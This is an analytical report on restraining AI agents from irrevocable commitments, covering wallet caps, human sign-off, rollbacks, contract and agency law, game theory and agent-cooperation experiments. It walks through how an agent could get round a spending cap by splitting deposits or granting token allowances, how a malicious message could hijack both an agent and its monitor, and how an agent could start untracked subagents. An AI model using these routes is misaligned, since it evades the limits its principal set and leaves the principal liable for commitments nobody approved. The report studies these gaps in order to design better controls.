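### Limits on what the agent can reach

A language model only produces text. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that the software around the model turns some of this text into requests to other systems, and that the model has to know which systems are available and how to format a request. Desai and Riedl think the interfaces to these systems can restrain software better than legal penalties, because fines don't deter software. In one of their examples, an agent tries to buy a rare book that competing pricing programs have pushed up to $24 million. The card company declines the payment because it exceeds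 the buyer's credit limit, so the agent's misjudgement costs the buyer nothing.

This protection is weaker if the agent can use a whole computer. Desai and Riedl mention OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's own machine and can execute any command a person could type there. Such an agent may find tools that nobody told it about. The limit therefore has to be enforced somewhere the agent can't change it, such as at the bank, in the wallet or on the network.

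#### A capped wallet

Suppose the buyer of the custom machine part gives its agent a blockchain wallet that is a program with rules about which transactions to allow. The agent can spend up to 2,000 a day on its own, and anything above that also needs a person's signature. The supplier wants 10,000 put in an escrow with no cancel function, and the agent decides to go ahead without asking anyone.

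The agent first tries to deposit the full 10,000. The wallet rejects the transaction because it exceeds the cap and has only the agent's signature. The agent then deposits 2,000 a day for five days, and the wallet allows each payment. After the fifth, all the money is in a contract that nobody on the buyer's side can cancel. The agent needn't be malicious to do this, since it may treat the rejection as an obstacle to finishing its task. A cap on the total amount locked up, rather than on each day's spending, would have blocked the second day's deposit.

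The agent could also commit money without making a payment. Many blockchain tokens let their owner grant another program an allowance, which is permission to withdraw up to a set amount later. If the agent grants the escrow an allowance of 10,000, no money leaves the wallet that day, so a cap that counts only payments has no effect. The escrow later collects the money through the token's own program, bypassing the wallet's rules. The principal can cancel the allowance only before the escrow uses it.

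A list of permitted contract functions can block all of these attempts. The wallet would allow only named operations on named contracts, such as deposits into escrows whose cancel function the principal has checked. But the list would also block the supplier's escrow when using it is sensible, so someone has to be available to approve exceptions. The list can also go out of date if a contract's owner can replace its code, since the new code may lack the cancel function that the principal checked.

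| What the agent tries | Daily cap of 2,000 | Cap of 2,000 on locked funds | List of permitted functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit 10,000 at once | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Deposit 2,000 on each of five days | Goes through | Stopped on the second day | Stopped |
| Grant an allowance of 10,000 | Goes through | Goes through, unless allowances count as locked funds | Stopped |
| Agree by email to buy the part, with no right to cancel | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through |

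As the email shows, these controls cover only the money in one wallet. The agent could also open a second wallet and ask customers to pay into it. Shavit and colleagues recommend network controls that confine an agent to monitored channels, which would make it harder to send such an email or use a second wallet. They also suggest sandboxing agents, but in 2023 they doubted that existing sandboxes could contain highly capable ones.

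#### Signatures, vetoes and time-outs

A principal can require a person to co-sign a transaction, or the wallet can hold the transaction for a day so that a person can veto it. If the reviewer is away for the weekend, a transaction that needs a signature won't go through, but one waiting for a veto will. A veto is therefore better suited to payments the principal could afford to lose, and a signature to commitments that nobody could cancel later.

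A delay also makes a wallet nearly useless for winning a commitment race. If an agent playing chicken has to wait a day before its deposit of 90 takes effect, the game will be over long before then. The other driver may see the pending deposit, but will know the principal can still stop it.

Both methods depend on the reviewer's attention. Chan and colleagues note that people may ignore warnings that are too frequent or complex, and may trust automated systems without checking them. Suppose an agent submits 100 payments a day for approval, and one in 1,000 would bind the principal irrevocably. The reviewer would see one such payment about every ten days, among roughly 1,000 harmless ones. Approving routine payments in advance would leave fewer to review. Shavit and colleagues raise the possibility of a minimum review time for costly actions, so that reviewers don't approve them without checking.

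They also suggest that agents periodically "time out" until a person reviews and reauthorises them, which limits how far a series of small commitments can go. With a time-out every three days, the agent in the example could have deposited 6,000 before someone had a chance to notice.

Companies that sell agents may not offer enough of these controls. Chan and colleagues note that an AI company could hesitate to let users limit activities it profits from, such as financial transactions.

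#### Weights, instructions and successors

To stop an agent from binding itself through its weights, standing instructions or successors, the principal can deny it write access to all three.

Access limits are easiest to apply to a model's weights. An agent that calls a model over the internet usually cannot alter it unless someone lets the agent start training runs. Standing instructions can be kept in a file that the agent can read but not edit. Memory is harder to protect, because an agent that works on something for weeks has to keep notes, and a note such as "never accept less than 60 per cent" may affect it much as an instruction would. The principal could delete notes after a certain time or have someone review them, but this would make the agent less useful.

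A sensible rule is that no subagent may have more permissions than the agent that started it, and that the principal can stop all subagents at once. To do that, the principal has to know they exist. Chan and colleagues propose IDs for agents, which could link subagents to the agent that created them. But an agent with money and open internet access might rent a server elsewhere and start a subagent there without an ID.

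A company that uses agents to develop new models can't entirely prevent them from influencing their successors, because that influence is part of the job. But it can require a person to approve what each successor is trained to do. The reviewer will catch an explicit instruction to demand 60 per cent, but may miss a bargaining style that the successor picks up from thousands of training examples.

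### Testing what the agent is inclined to do

Access controls can fail, so it also matters whether the agent would try to bind itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda describes planned tests for one version of this problem. The tests are meant to identify models that endorse irreversible commitments without considering more robust alternatives, particularly commitments that could rule out safe Pareto improvements. They include cases where the user specifically asks for such a commitment, so a model can fail by complying.

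CLR also plans to test whether models look for other options before making a high-stakes decision, when they have a clear reason to and enough time and tools. Further tests would check whether models fail to suggest an SPI when one is clearly advisable, misunderstand what an SPI is, reject one because of muddled reasoning about the other side's incentives, or are overconfident about questions that experts disagree on.

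The tests would become more realistic in stages, starting with conversations, then moving to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents, and then to simulated environments such as MACHIAVELLI (a collection of text adventure games) and Welfare Diplomacy (a variant of the board game *Diplomacy*). CLR would also try simple remedies, such as giving models good material on SPIs to read, and would share its data with safety teams at AI companies. The agenda is mainly a plan, though it links to one preliminary example.

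#### How much a clean result would show

CLR expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unsure how well evidence from current models will apply to future ones. Tests can easily miss rare failures. If a model makes a reckless commitment with probability *p* in each case, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 tests without a failure, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 per cent.

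A company whose agents face 10,000 such choices a year could then see 100 reckless commitments. To lower that estimate to one, it would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. This assumes that the tests resemble the agents' real work, but Shi and colleagues found that a model's honesty can vary widely from one game to another.

#### Side effects of correcting the model

CLR warns that trying to stop models from ruling out SPIs could have large negative side effects, even if keeping SPIs available is good in itself. For example, a model might delay commitments that would have supported an SPI. This is partly why CLR focuses on narrow capability failures instead of trying to change how models bargain in general.

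A test of only reckless commitments would miss this kind of damage, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The test should also include commitments the model ought to accept. Suppose one in five proposed commitments is reckless and would lose 40, while the others would each gain 10. The acceptance rates in this table are invented.

| | Accepts reckless commitments | Accepts sensible commitments | Average value per proposal |
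|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 30% | 90% | 4.8 |
| After extra training | 5% | 50% | 3.6 |

The training eliminates five sixths of the reckless commitments but leaves the principal worse off, because the model now also refuses many good deals. If a reckless commitment lost 400 instead of 40, the training would instead raise the average value from −16.8 to 0. Whether the added caution helps therefore depends on the stakes, so a developer might want more of it in a model that negotiates between governments than in one that buys machine parts.

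### Undoing a commitment afterwards

Chan and colleagues use "rollbacks" to mean ways of voiding or undoing an agent's actions. A rollback requires a mechanism that can reverse the action and a way for someone to use or request it. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and US federal law lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. Chan and colleagues also cite software by Patil and colleagues (2024) that can restore a language model's working environment to a saved state.

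How much a rollback can repair depends on what the agent did. Restoring an earlier copy of its memory and instructions would remove a rule it had written for itself, such as never accepting less than 60 per cent, but wouldn't release the principal from a contract the agent had signed or make a rival forget a threat. The principal can recover money the agent put in a smart contract only if the contract allows it or the recipient returns the money. Chan and colleagues note that some actions, such as physical harm by a robot, can't be undone, and that prevention or compensation may be better in such cases.

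The other party to a transaction may also object to making it reversible. Chan and colleagues point out that online merchants could find it hard to predict demand if the rate at which customers undid orders varied a lot. The supplier of the machine part has a stronger objection, because a reversible payment brings back the hold-up problem.

A narrower right might be acceptable. In an example from Chan and colleagues, two users let their agents trade on condition that the transaction will be reversed if an independent third party finds that one agent jailbroke the other (tricked it into ignoring its rules). The escrow for the machine part could include a similar clause. The buyer couldn't use it to force down the price, but would have some protection if the supplier's agent had manipulated the buyer's agent. The commitment would still be irrevocable in the strict sense, because the third party,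 not anyone on the buyer's side, would decide whether to reverse it.

#### Who pays for the mistakes

Easy rollbacks can also make people careless. If someone else bears the cost of an agent's mistakes, developers have less reason to build good oversight and users have less reason to watch their agents. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, with premiums, deductibles or co-payments.

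Users may have to bear a large share of the loss before they have a financial reason to review an agent's commitments. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly committing 10,000, an expected loss of 100. A careful review costs the user 40 and halves the risk, which reduces the expected loss by 50. A user who bears the whole loss will do the review. If rollbacks are free, the user saves nothing by reviewing and won't do it. With a co-payment, the review is worthwhile only if the user bears more than 80 per cent of the loss, since the user's share of the 50 saved must exceed 40.

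### Laws that already limit irrevocability

A rollback is much easier if the contract was built so that it can be stopped. The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) requires this of smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. Under Article 36, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VIII* reproduces, vendors of applications that use these contracts must ensure "safe termination and interruption". If there is no vendor, the duty falls on anyone whose business involves deploying the contracts for others. The Act has applied since 12 September 2025.

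Article 36 covers few of the commitments an AI agent might make. It doesn't cover the escrow for the machine part, because the escrow carries out a purchase rather than an agreement to share data. According to the Act's recitals, in a copy published by DATUREX, the requirements also don't apply to contracts that a vendor develops exclusively for internal use.

According to the recitals, the requirement for contracts to be stoppable implies mutual consent by the parties. If neither party can stop a contract without the other's agreement, the contract could comply with Article 36 and still be irrevocable in the sense used here. The article would protect the parties when both want to stop a program, but not when only one wants to get out of a bad decision.

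The EU may remove Article 36. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed removing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text dated 29 May 2026, also supports removal. It cites the lack of harmonised standards, unclear terms such as "robustness", and the concern that a stopping mechanism might be incompatible with public blockchains whose records nobody can change.

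The last reason is weaker than it looks. Even if a blockchain's past records are permanent, a contract on it can include a function that stops future payments, as the first version of the escrow did. This is harder when the contract has no owner, because someone would have to decide who may use that function.

Article 36 was still law when Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* described the Council's position in July 2026. The text removing it could still change, and the European Parliament had assigned that text to two committees.

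#### Withdrawing an agent's authority

Desai and Riedl cite the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US common law, under which a principal can end the relationship by revoking the agent's authority. The principal can generally do so even after promising not to, but may have to pay damages for breaking the promise. The law thus already prevents most principals from giving an agent permanent authority.

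These rules developed for human agents, and Desai and Riedl argue that they don't apply directly to software, which can't consent to a legal relationship. For an AI agent, revoking authority would mean cancelling its access and telling the people it deals with.

Revocation doesn't undo contracts the agent has already made. Later contracts may also bind the principal if the other party reasonably believed the agent still had authority. If the food company shuts its agent out of the system but doesn't tell the warehouse, an acceptance the agent sends from another account may still bind the company.

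A power given as security is another exception. For instance, a borrower may authorise a lender to sell pledged goods if the borrower doesn't repay. The borrower can't normally revoke this authority, because it exists to protect the lender. If the lender used an AI agent to sell the goods, the borrower would have no right to stop the agent.

An agent may also have more authority than its principal realises. In Desai and Riedl's example, an assistant who must get an urgent document to another city by 9 a.m. the next day probably has implied authority to choose a $150 courier over a $75 postal service. A principal who wants a restriction to have legal effect should therefore state it explicitly to the agent and to the companies the agent deals with.

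#### Offers that expire

In US contract law, someone who makes an offer can usually withdraw it until the other side accepts. They can normally do this even if they promised to keep the offer open, unless the other side gave something in return for that promise.

Section 2-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial transactions, makes an exception for merchants who buy or sell goods. A merchant who promises in a signed writing to hold an offer open can't withdraw it during the stated period, or for a reasonable time if the writing states none. But this rule makes the offer irrevocable for at most three months. If the supplier's agent validly promises to hold a price of 10,000 for six months, the supplier can withdraw the offer after three, unless the buyer has already accepted it.

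The limit is easy to avoid. If the buyer pays for the promise, it becomes an option contract, which can last longer than three months. Once the buyer accepts the offer, both sides are bound by the resulting contract, however long it runs. The section also doesn't cover services, land or threats. Still, it is a useful model for restricting AI agents, because it lets merchants make a firm commitment without anyone's permission but limits how long that commitment can last if the buyer hasn't paid for it.

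#### Mistakes in automated deals

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which nearly every US state has adopted, allows automated programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A principal therefore can't escape a contract just because no human approved it. In a Canadian case that Desai and Riedl mention, Air Canada was liable after its customer service chatbot promised a price the airline didn't want to offer.

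Section 10 of UETA lets a person undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's automated agent. For example, a person might order 1,000 machine parts from a seller's agent when they meant to order 10. If the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error, they can avoid the order, provided they notify the seller promptly, take reasonable steps to return the parts, and haven't benefited from them. The parties can't remove this protection by agreement.

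But this protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated agent. It doesn't help a company whose own agent orders 1,000 parts by mistake, and it doesn't apply when both sides use agents and no person makes the error.

Another part of section 10 could help companies that agree in advance on a procedure for detecting errors. If only one party follows the procedure, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it. For example, two companies could require their agents to repeat the quantity and the cancellation terms before an order counts. Other errors fall under the ordinary law of mistake and whatever the contract provides.

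These rules depend on whether someone can enforce them. If a court decides that the buyer may withdraw from the escrow, the program will still pay the supplier when the part arrives. The supplier may then have to repay the money, but the buyer has to find the supplier and recover it, which may be impossible if the supplier is anonymous or outside the court's reach.

### What none of these controls reaches

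A public vow never to negotiate requires no payment, contract or change to the agent's code. A principal could have a second AI check the agent's messages before they go out, but statements like "this is our final offer" are normal in a negotiation, and a filter that blocked every firm statement would make the agent a poor negotiator. The same words can also be harmless in a private chat but binding when said in front of a company's other creditors.

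Shavit and colleagues point out that a malicious message that hijacks an agent may also hijack the AI monitoring it, so nobody learns of the problem. A monitor as large as the agent's own model can also double the running cost, which gives competing companies a reason to cut back on monitoring.

Reputation is even harder to control, because there may be no single act to approve or block. Suppose an agent rejects every offer below 60 per cent in 500 small negotiations. Each rejection is revocable and matters little on its own, but by the end rivals expect the agent to hold out, and giving way once may encourage all of them to demand more. The principal has acquired something close to a commitment without deciding to make one. Someone would have to review the agent's behaviour over months to notice this, and by then it might be hard to change.

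### How the other side could check

Other companies may want to know whether an agent is restricted. A rival has less reason to hurry to lock in a demand if it is sure the agent can't lock one in. A supplier needs to know whether the agent's agreement to an escrow is valid or a person still has to sign.

A principal can enforce the limit on contracts largely by announcing it. Under agency law, a company that knows an agent has no authority to accept irrevocable terms can't normally hold the principal to them, so the company has its own reason to ask for a human signature. Shavit and colleagues similarly suggest that an airline could require explicit human consent for purchases, which would protect customers whose agents buy the wrong ticket. But an announcement doesn't stop the agent from putting money into a smart contract, because the program will pay out whether or not the agent had authority.

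If the agent uses a blockchain wallet with public code, the other side can read the wallet's spending cap and list of permitted functions. For restrictions that aren't public, Chan and colleagues propose certificates that describe, for example, which tools an agent can use and how much autonomy it has. Anyone relying on a certificate would have to confirm that it belongs to the agent they are dealing with and is still accurate. If an agent was certified as unable to start subagents, for example, the certificate would no longer be accurate once someone gave it that ability.

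Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues describe TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. Edelman (2009) found that sites it had certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites. The same could happen with AI agents, because a principal planning to surprise its rivals has much to gain from having its agent certified as unable to commit.

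Even an accurate certificate is of limited use if the principal can lift the restriction in a second. The wallet's code could require any change to its rules to be announced publicly one day before it takes effect, so that a rival could rely on the current rules for at least a day at a time.

Neither a certificate nor the wallet's code can show that the principal has no other wallet or agent. Linking every agent to a legal identity would make it harder to hide an agent, but Chan and colleagues warn that such records could expose private information and IDs could help attackers target particular agents. Even if a rival could identify all the principal's agents, the principal could still make the commitment in person.

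## What agents lose when they cannot bind themselves

The main objection to the restriction is that agents also need commitments in order to cooperate. An agent that can't lock in a threat usually can't lock in a promise either, and some conflicts happen because nobody could make a promise the other side believed.

Dafoe and colleagues give an example from traffic. A driver wants to cross several busy lanes, and the driver in the next lane would make room, but only if sure that the first driver will keep moving and not stay in front. They see the same problem among countries, which may agree to share supplies in a pandemic but face great pressure to break the agreement once the crisis arrives.

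### Wars that a believable promise could prevent

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some peaceful settlement that both prefer to war. Fearon (1995) and Powell (2006), political scientists whom Hammond and colleagues cite, explain that states may fight anyway if the settlement depends on a promise that one side will later have no reason to keep. This is called a commitment problem.

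Suppose states A and B dispute a territory that is worth 100 a year for two years. If they fight this year, A wins with probability 0.7. B is growing stronger, so A's probability of winning will fall to 0.2 next year. The winner keeps the territory, and a war costs each side 20. These numbers are invented.

If A attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120, and B expects 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40. Both would do better if A held the whole territory this year and B paid A 30 next year, which would give A 130 and B 70. But next year a war will be worth 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0 to A, so B could refuse to pay and A would gain nothing by attacking. Without the payment, peace is worth only 100 to A, so A attacks now. If B could irrevocably put the 30 in escrow today, A would not attack.

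Hammond and colleagues mention the hypothesis that Germany's fear of Russia's growing power was a major cause of the First World War. If Russia could have credibly committed not to expand its influence, Germany might have had alternatives to fighting.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* adds that states unable to make credible commitments also suffer in peacetime, through arms races, monitoring and lost trade. AIs that could commit much more reliably than people might avoid these harms. But according to the post, they probably won't have this ability early on. AIs built with current methods may be opaque to each other, and independently trained AIs could be worse than people at proving their honesty, since people share an evolutionary history that adapted them to living together. If so, the restriction would take little from agents at first, and more as they became more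 transparent to each other.

Hammond and colleagues call the ability to commit dual-use, and add that it can let an agent shift risks onto others. They look for measures that favour the beneficial uses, but accept that nobody can entirely separate these from the harmful ones.

### Two programs that read each other

The prisoner's dilemma shows most clearly what a binding promise adds. In this version, to defect is to cheat, and A's payoff comes first.

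| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Since defecting always pays more (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), both players get 1, although both could have had 3.

A freely revocable promise doesn't help players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B both announce that they will cooperate, but either can withdraw without penalty until they act. When it's time to act, A still gets 5 rather than 3 by defecting if B cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if B defects. B faces the same payoffs, so both withdraw.

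Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing:

```
read the other side's program
if it is identical to this one:   cooperate
otherwise:                        defect
```

If both submit this program, both get 3. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, which Tennenholtz (2004) called a program equilibrium. This equilibrium depends on the programs being final. If A could wait until B's program had read A's and then swap in one that defects, A would get 5, and B would have no reason to rely on what its program read.

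Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that this scheme is fragile because it requires identical programs. In their example, two AIs each manage a charitable fund with $10,000. Each fund values a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both clean their streets, each fund gets 30,000 units, and if both fight global warming, each gets 40,000. But a fund that cleans its streets while the other fights global warming gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. The two AIs would probably contain different code for their different causes, so a test for identical programs would fail even if both were willing to cooperate.

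Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a more robust program, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019. It cooperates without running a simulation 1 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates without simulating, after about 100 steps on average. The earlier simulations then copy that move in turn, so both programs cooperate. With the payoffs above, a program that always defects would get only about 1.04 against this program, compared with 3 for one that cooperates.

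Readable programs still don't settle how the players should share the gains. B could submit a program that cooperates half the time if A's program always cooperates, and always defects otherwise. If A sees this program before submitting its own, A's best reply is to always cooperate, which gives A 1.5 and B 4. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that readable programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure alone, which here is 1. Agents that can cooperate this way therefore still have a reason to publish their terms first.

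### A deposit as a middle course

A promise can be credible without being irrevocable. Suppose each player leaves a deposit *d* with a third party and forfeits it by defecting. Defecting against a player who cooperates is then worth 5 − *d*, which is less than the 3 from cooperating if *d* is above 2. Defecting against a player who also defects is worth 1 − *d*, which is less than the 0 from cooperating if *d* is above 1. A deposit above 2 therefore makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does.

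Who receives a cheater's deposit also matters. If the third party keeps it, a player who cooperated and was cheated is left with 0. If a deposit of 3 goes to the cheated player instead, that player gets 3, the same as if both had cooperated.

| With deposits of 3, paid to the other player | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

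Given the payoffs in this table, neither player would choose to forfeit the deposit, so in that sense it binds them as firmly as the deposit of 90 binds the driver in the game of chicken. The promise is still revocable, because something the table leaves out could go wrong. Suppose A's principal discovers that cooperating would cost an extra 10. Keeping the promise would leave A with −7, while breaking it and paying the 3 would leave A with 2. A can break the promise at a bearable cost, and B loses nothing.

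The two games require deposits of very different sizes. A deposit backing a promise only has to exceed the gain from cheating, which is 2 here. In chicken, a deposit backing Daring has to exceed 80, although Daring can win at most 30 more than Swerving. A limit on cancellation costs will therefore often allow promises but stop the most dangerous demands. But a promise to deliver something valuable may need a large deposit, and a threat that costs little to carry out needs only a small one.

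The two deposits also have to take effect together. If only A has left one, A cooperates and B defects, so A gets 0 and B gets 5. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) cites a proof by Jackson and Wilkie (2005) that payments that each player commits to separately don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Later schemes let players build up their payments in steps, or require them to accept a contract before it takes effect.

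With a deposit, someone must judge whether a player defected. Willis and colleagues propose instead that players agree beforehand to give each other a share of whatever they earn. In this game, the share must exceed 40 per cent. At exactly 40 per cent, a player who defects against a cooperator keeps 60 per cent of 5, which is 3, no more than they would get if both cooperated. The players need a way to measure earnings, but nobody has to decide what counts as cheating.

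### When only one side holds back

The restriction also puts an agent at a disadvantage against rivals that don't follow it. In the game of chicken, if B knows that A can't commit, B can throw out its steering wheel and get 10, while A Swerves and gets −20. Hammond and colleagues note that the ability to commit, if used carefully, generally empowers whoever has it.

How much A loses by holding back depends on what would have happened otherwise. In the race described earlier, each driver averages −5 if commitments are visible instantly, about −14 if they become visible after a twentieth of the period, and about −23 if they become visible after a tenth. Holding back leaves A 15 worse off in the first case, about 6 worse off in the second, and about 3 better off in the third. It also means that B has no reason to hurry and nobody crashes.

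But B gains 10 from every such dispute, so it has a reason to start more of them. Other agents that learn about A's restriction will have the same reason. A would lose 200 in ten disputes that would otherwise never have arisen, and that loss could easily exceed what it saves by avoiding crashes.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent A that can't commit may still be able to cooperate with an agent B that can. If B can see what A does before acting, B can commit to cooperating if and only if A has cooperated. A then cooperates and both get 3. In trade, an agent unable to commit to paying later would have to pay in advance and rely on the supplier's commitment to deliver. If neither side can commit, neither can safely go first.

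### Ways to reduce the loss

#### Letting the principal commit

The restriction still lets a person sign the contract or leave the deposit. This preserves most of the benefit of a large deal, but approving a small one may cost more than the deal is worth. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an enforceable agreement raises each side's payoff from 1 to 3, so a principal whose time spent approving it costs more than 2 would do better without the agreement.

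Approving a range of terms in advance, as with the storage contracts, would avoid most of this loss. For example, the agent could be allowed to leave a deposit of up to 3, payable to the other side, whenever the other side leaves the same amount.

The principal could also commit in a game of chicken, so a rival can't assume that a restricted agent will always give way. This protects the agent only if the principal can act in time, and it brings the principal into the race to commit first.

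#### A joint limit

If all major developers adopted the restriction together, no agent would be at a disadvantage. In chicken, the agents need not lose much by this. If they agree to the coin toss described earlier, each gets −5 on average. Neither has to bind itself to the result, because the loser would rather Swerve than crash and the winner would rather Dare than Swerve.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a coin toss can't stop either player from defecting. If neither agent can commit to cooperating and they will never meet again, each gets a payoff of 1 instead of 3. Agents therefore lose least from the restriction in disputes like chicken, where a coin toss can decide who yields and commitments are also the most dangerous.

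A joint limit would be hard to maintain, because a developer that secretly lifted the restriction could get its customers 10 in a game of chicken against a restricted agent. If every developer lifted it and the delay was a tenth of the period, each side would get about −23. A developer that knew its rivals had lifted the restriction would then do slightly better to keep it, so the developers would themselves be playing something like chicken.

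Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss research on a similar problem, in which players take turns giving up options. Each step has to be verifiable, and the steps have to be ordered so that no player has a reason to stop halfway. Developers might begin with something easy to check, such as wallets that can't make irrevocable deposits. But an order that works doesn't always exist, and finding out whether one does can be computationally very hard. Giving up options is itself a commitment, so people would have to make it.

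#### Allowing promises but not threats

It would be better still to let agents make promises and forbid only threats, but this is difficult because a promise can make a threat more effective. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, works better if the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the data after payment. The victim would want the attacker to keep that promise, but it also makes the extortion more profitable.

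One possible test is whether the other side would want the commitment to stand. Another is whether the other side is at least as well off as if the agent had left it alone. The two tests give different results in several cases.

| Commitment | Would the other side want it to stand? | Is the other side at least as well off as if left alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit of 3, payable to the other side | Yes | Yes |
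| Attacker's promise to restore data after payment | Yes | No |
| Program that cooperates half the time if the other always does | Yes, if the alternative is that both defect | Yes |
| House seller's binding minimum of $19,000 | No | Yes |
| Vow to retaliate if attacked | No | Yes, unless it attacks |

The first test permits the ransomware attacker's commitment. The second forbids it but permits the seller's minimum price, which could conflict with the buyer's own binding limit of $16,000 and prevent a sale that both wanted. Requiring a commitment to pass both tests would stop the attacker and the seller, but it would also forbid the vow to retaliate, which may be what keeps the peace.

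The program that cooperates half the time still passes when both tests are applied. It contains no threat by Schelling's definition, because if A defected, B would prefer to defect anyway. B commits only to a promise to cooperate sometimes, and with that promise B gets 4 while A gets 1.5. Agents would therefore still have a reason to rush to make one-sided offers if threats were banned.

Hammond and colleagues note that even among people, it isn't always obvious which commitments are desirable. For example, a state that refuses to negotiate with terrorists may sacrifice some lives now but save more in the long term. A rule for agents could avoid much of this argument by allowing commitments that both sides accept and either can leave for a limited fee. The rule would need to ban extortion separately, since a ransomware victim may also accept the attacker's terms.

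### Experiments with binding agreements

#### Agents trained by trial and error

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) tested contracts between agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. One agent could propose payments that depended on what the agents did, and any other agent could veto the contract. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gained 1 by cheating a cooperator, so a fine of 1.5 paid to the other agent was enough to make cooperation the best choice.

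Researchers trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five environments. In one, called Cleanup, agents earned rewards by eating apples, which grew only if an agent cleaned a nearby river. Cleaning earned no reward, so selfish agents neglected it, but under a contract the others could transfer some of their own rewards to agents that cleaned.

With contracts, agents in the prisoner's dilemma reached the best possible total reward at all three group sizes. Agents trained separately did far worse, and so did agents that could only give each other gifts. Standard training worked poorly in Cleanup with four or eight agents. Agents first trained under randomly chosen contracts did at least as well there as a single controller for all the agents.

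The contracts changed the agents' rewards directly, so the agents could not break them. In the theory behind the experiment, the agent that proposes the contract takes the entire gain from it. If several agents can propose contracts, the best total outcome is no longer guaranteed.

#### Language models with contracts and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways to help language models cooperate. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where all players gain if everyone cooperates but each is tempted not to. They told each model to maximise its own points. They ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

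In the contract condition, each model proposed a contract that set payments based on the players' actions. The models voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if they all accepted it. In the mediator condition, the models voted on published rules for a third party, which then acted for any model that delegated its choice. In the table, 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

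| Condition | Average across all models | After less successful models die out |
|---|---|---|
| Single game, no help | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated games with changing partners and a record of past behaviour | 23–32% | Not calculated |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | Almost 100% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to models that earn more. Contracts and mediators did best with the original mix of models. But after users had switched, models that kept meeting the same partner did almost as well without binding themselves to anything. The restriction may therefore do little harm between long-standing partners and much more between strangers, because a record of past behaviour was a poor substitute for a contract.

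The gains from contracts were also uneven. The version of Gemini 3 Flash that didn't reason before answering earned 114 per cent of the full-cooperation payoff on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

These experiments measure what agents gain from commitments but provide little evidence about the dangers. The system enforced every contract automatically and could monitor every action. None of the four games resembled the game of chicken, and no model could lock in a demand without the others' consent.

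#### Language models that write readable programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied programs that can read each other's code, using the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as above. They first asked models to read 239 strategies written by people and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. With the strategies' names hidden, the best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced nearly all the meaningful words in the code with random strings, it was still right 84 per cent of the time.

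Suppose B reads A's program and cooperates if it predicts that A will, and the prediction is right with probability *a*. On average, A gets 3*a* by cooperating and 5(1 − *a*) + *a* by defecting. Cooperating is better for A if *a* is above 5/7, which suggests that a reader would need to be right more than about 71 per cent of the time. The best models pass this threshold, but they were tested on strategies that nobody had written to fool them.

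Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each of the ten runs had ten stages, with ten rounds of play per stage. They told some agents only to maximise their payoffs, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other side, and some to use deception where it helped.

The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. But in simulations of which types would spread, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents that simply maximised their payoffs took over.

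This is weak evidence that readable programs made the difference. The programs read each other's code most in the first stage and much less later, when the agents in the prisoner's dilemma settled on simple strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection. Those strategies work because the game repeats. An agent could also replace its program after each stage, so no commitment lasted longer than ten rounds.

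#### Contracts that agents can break or reopen

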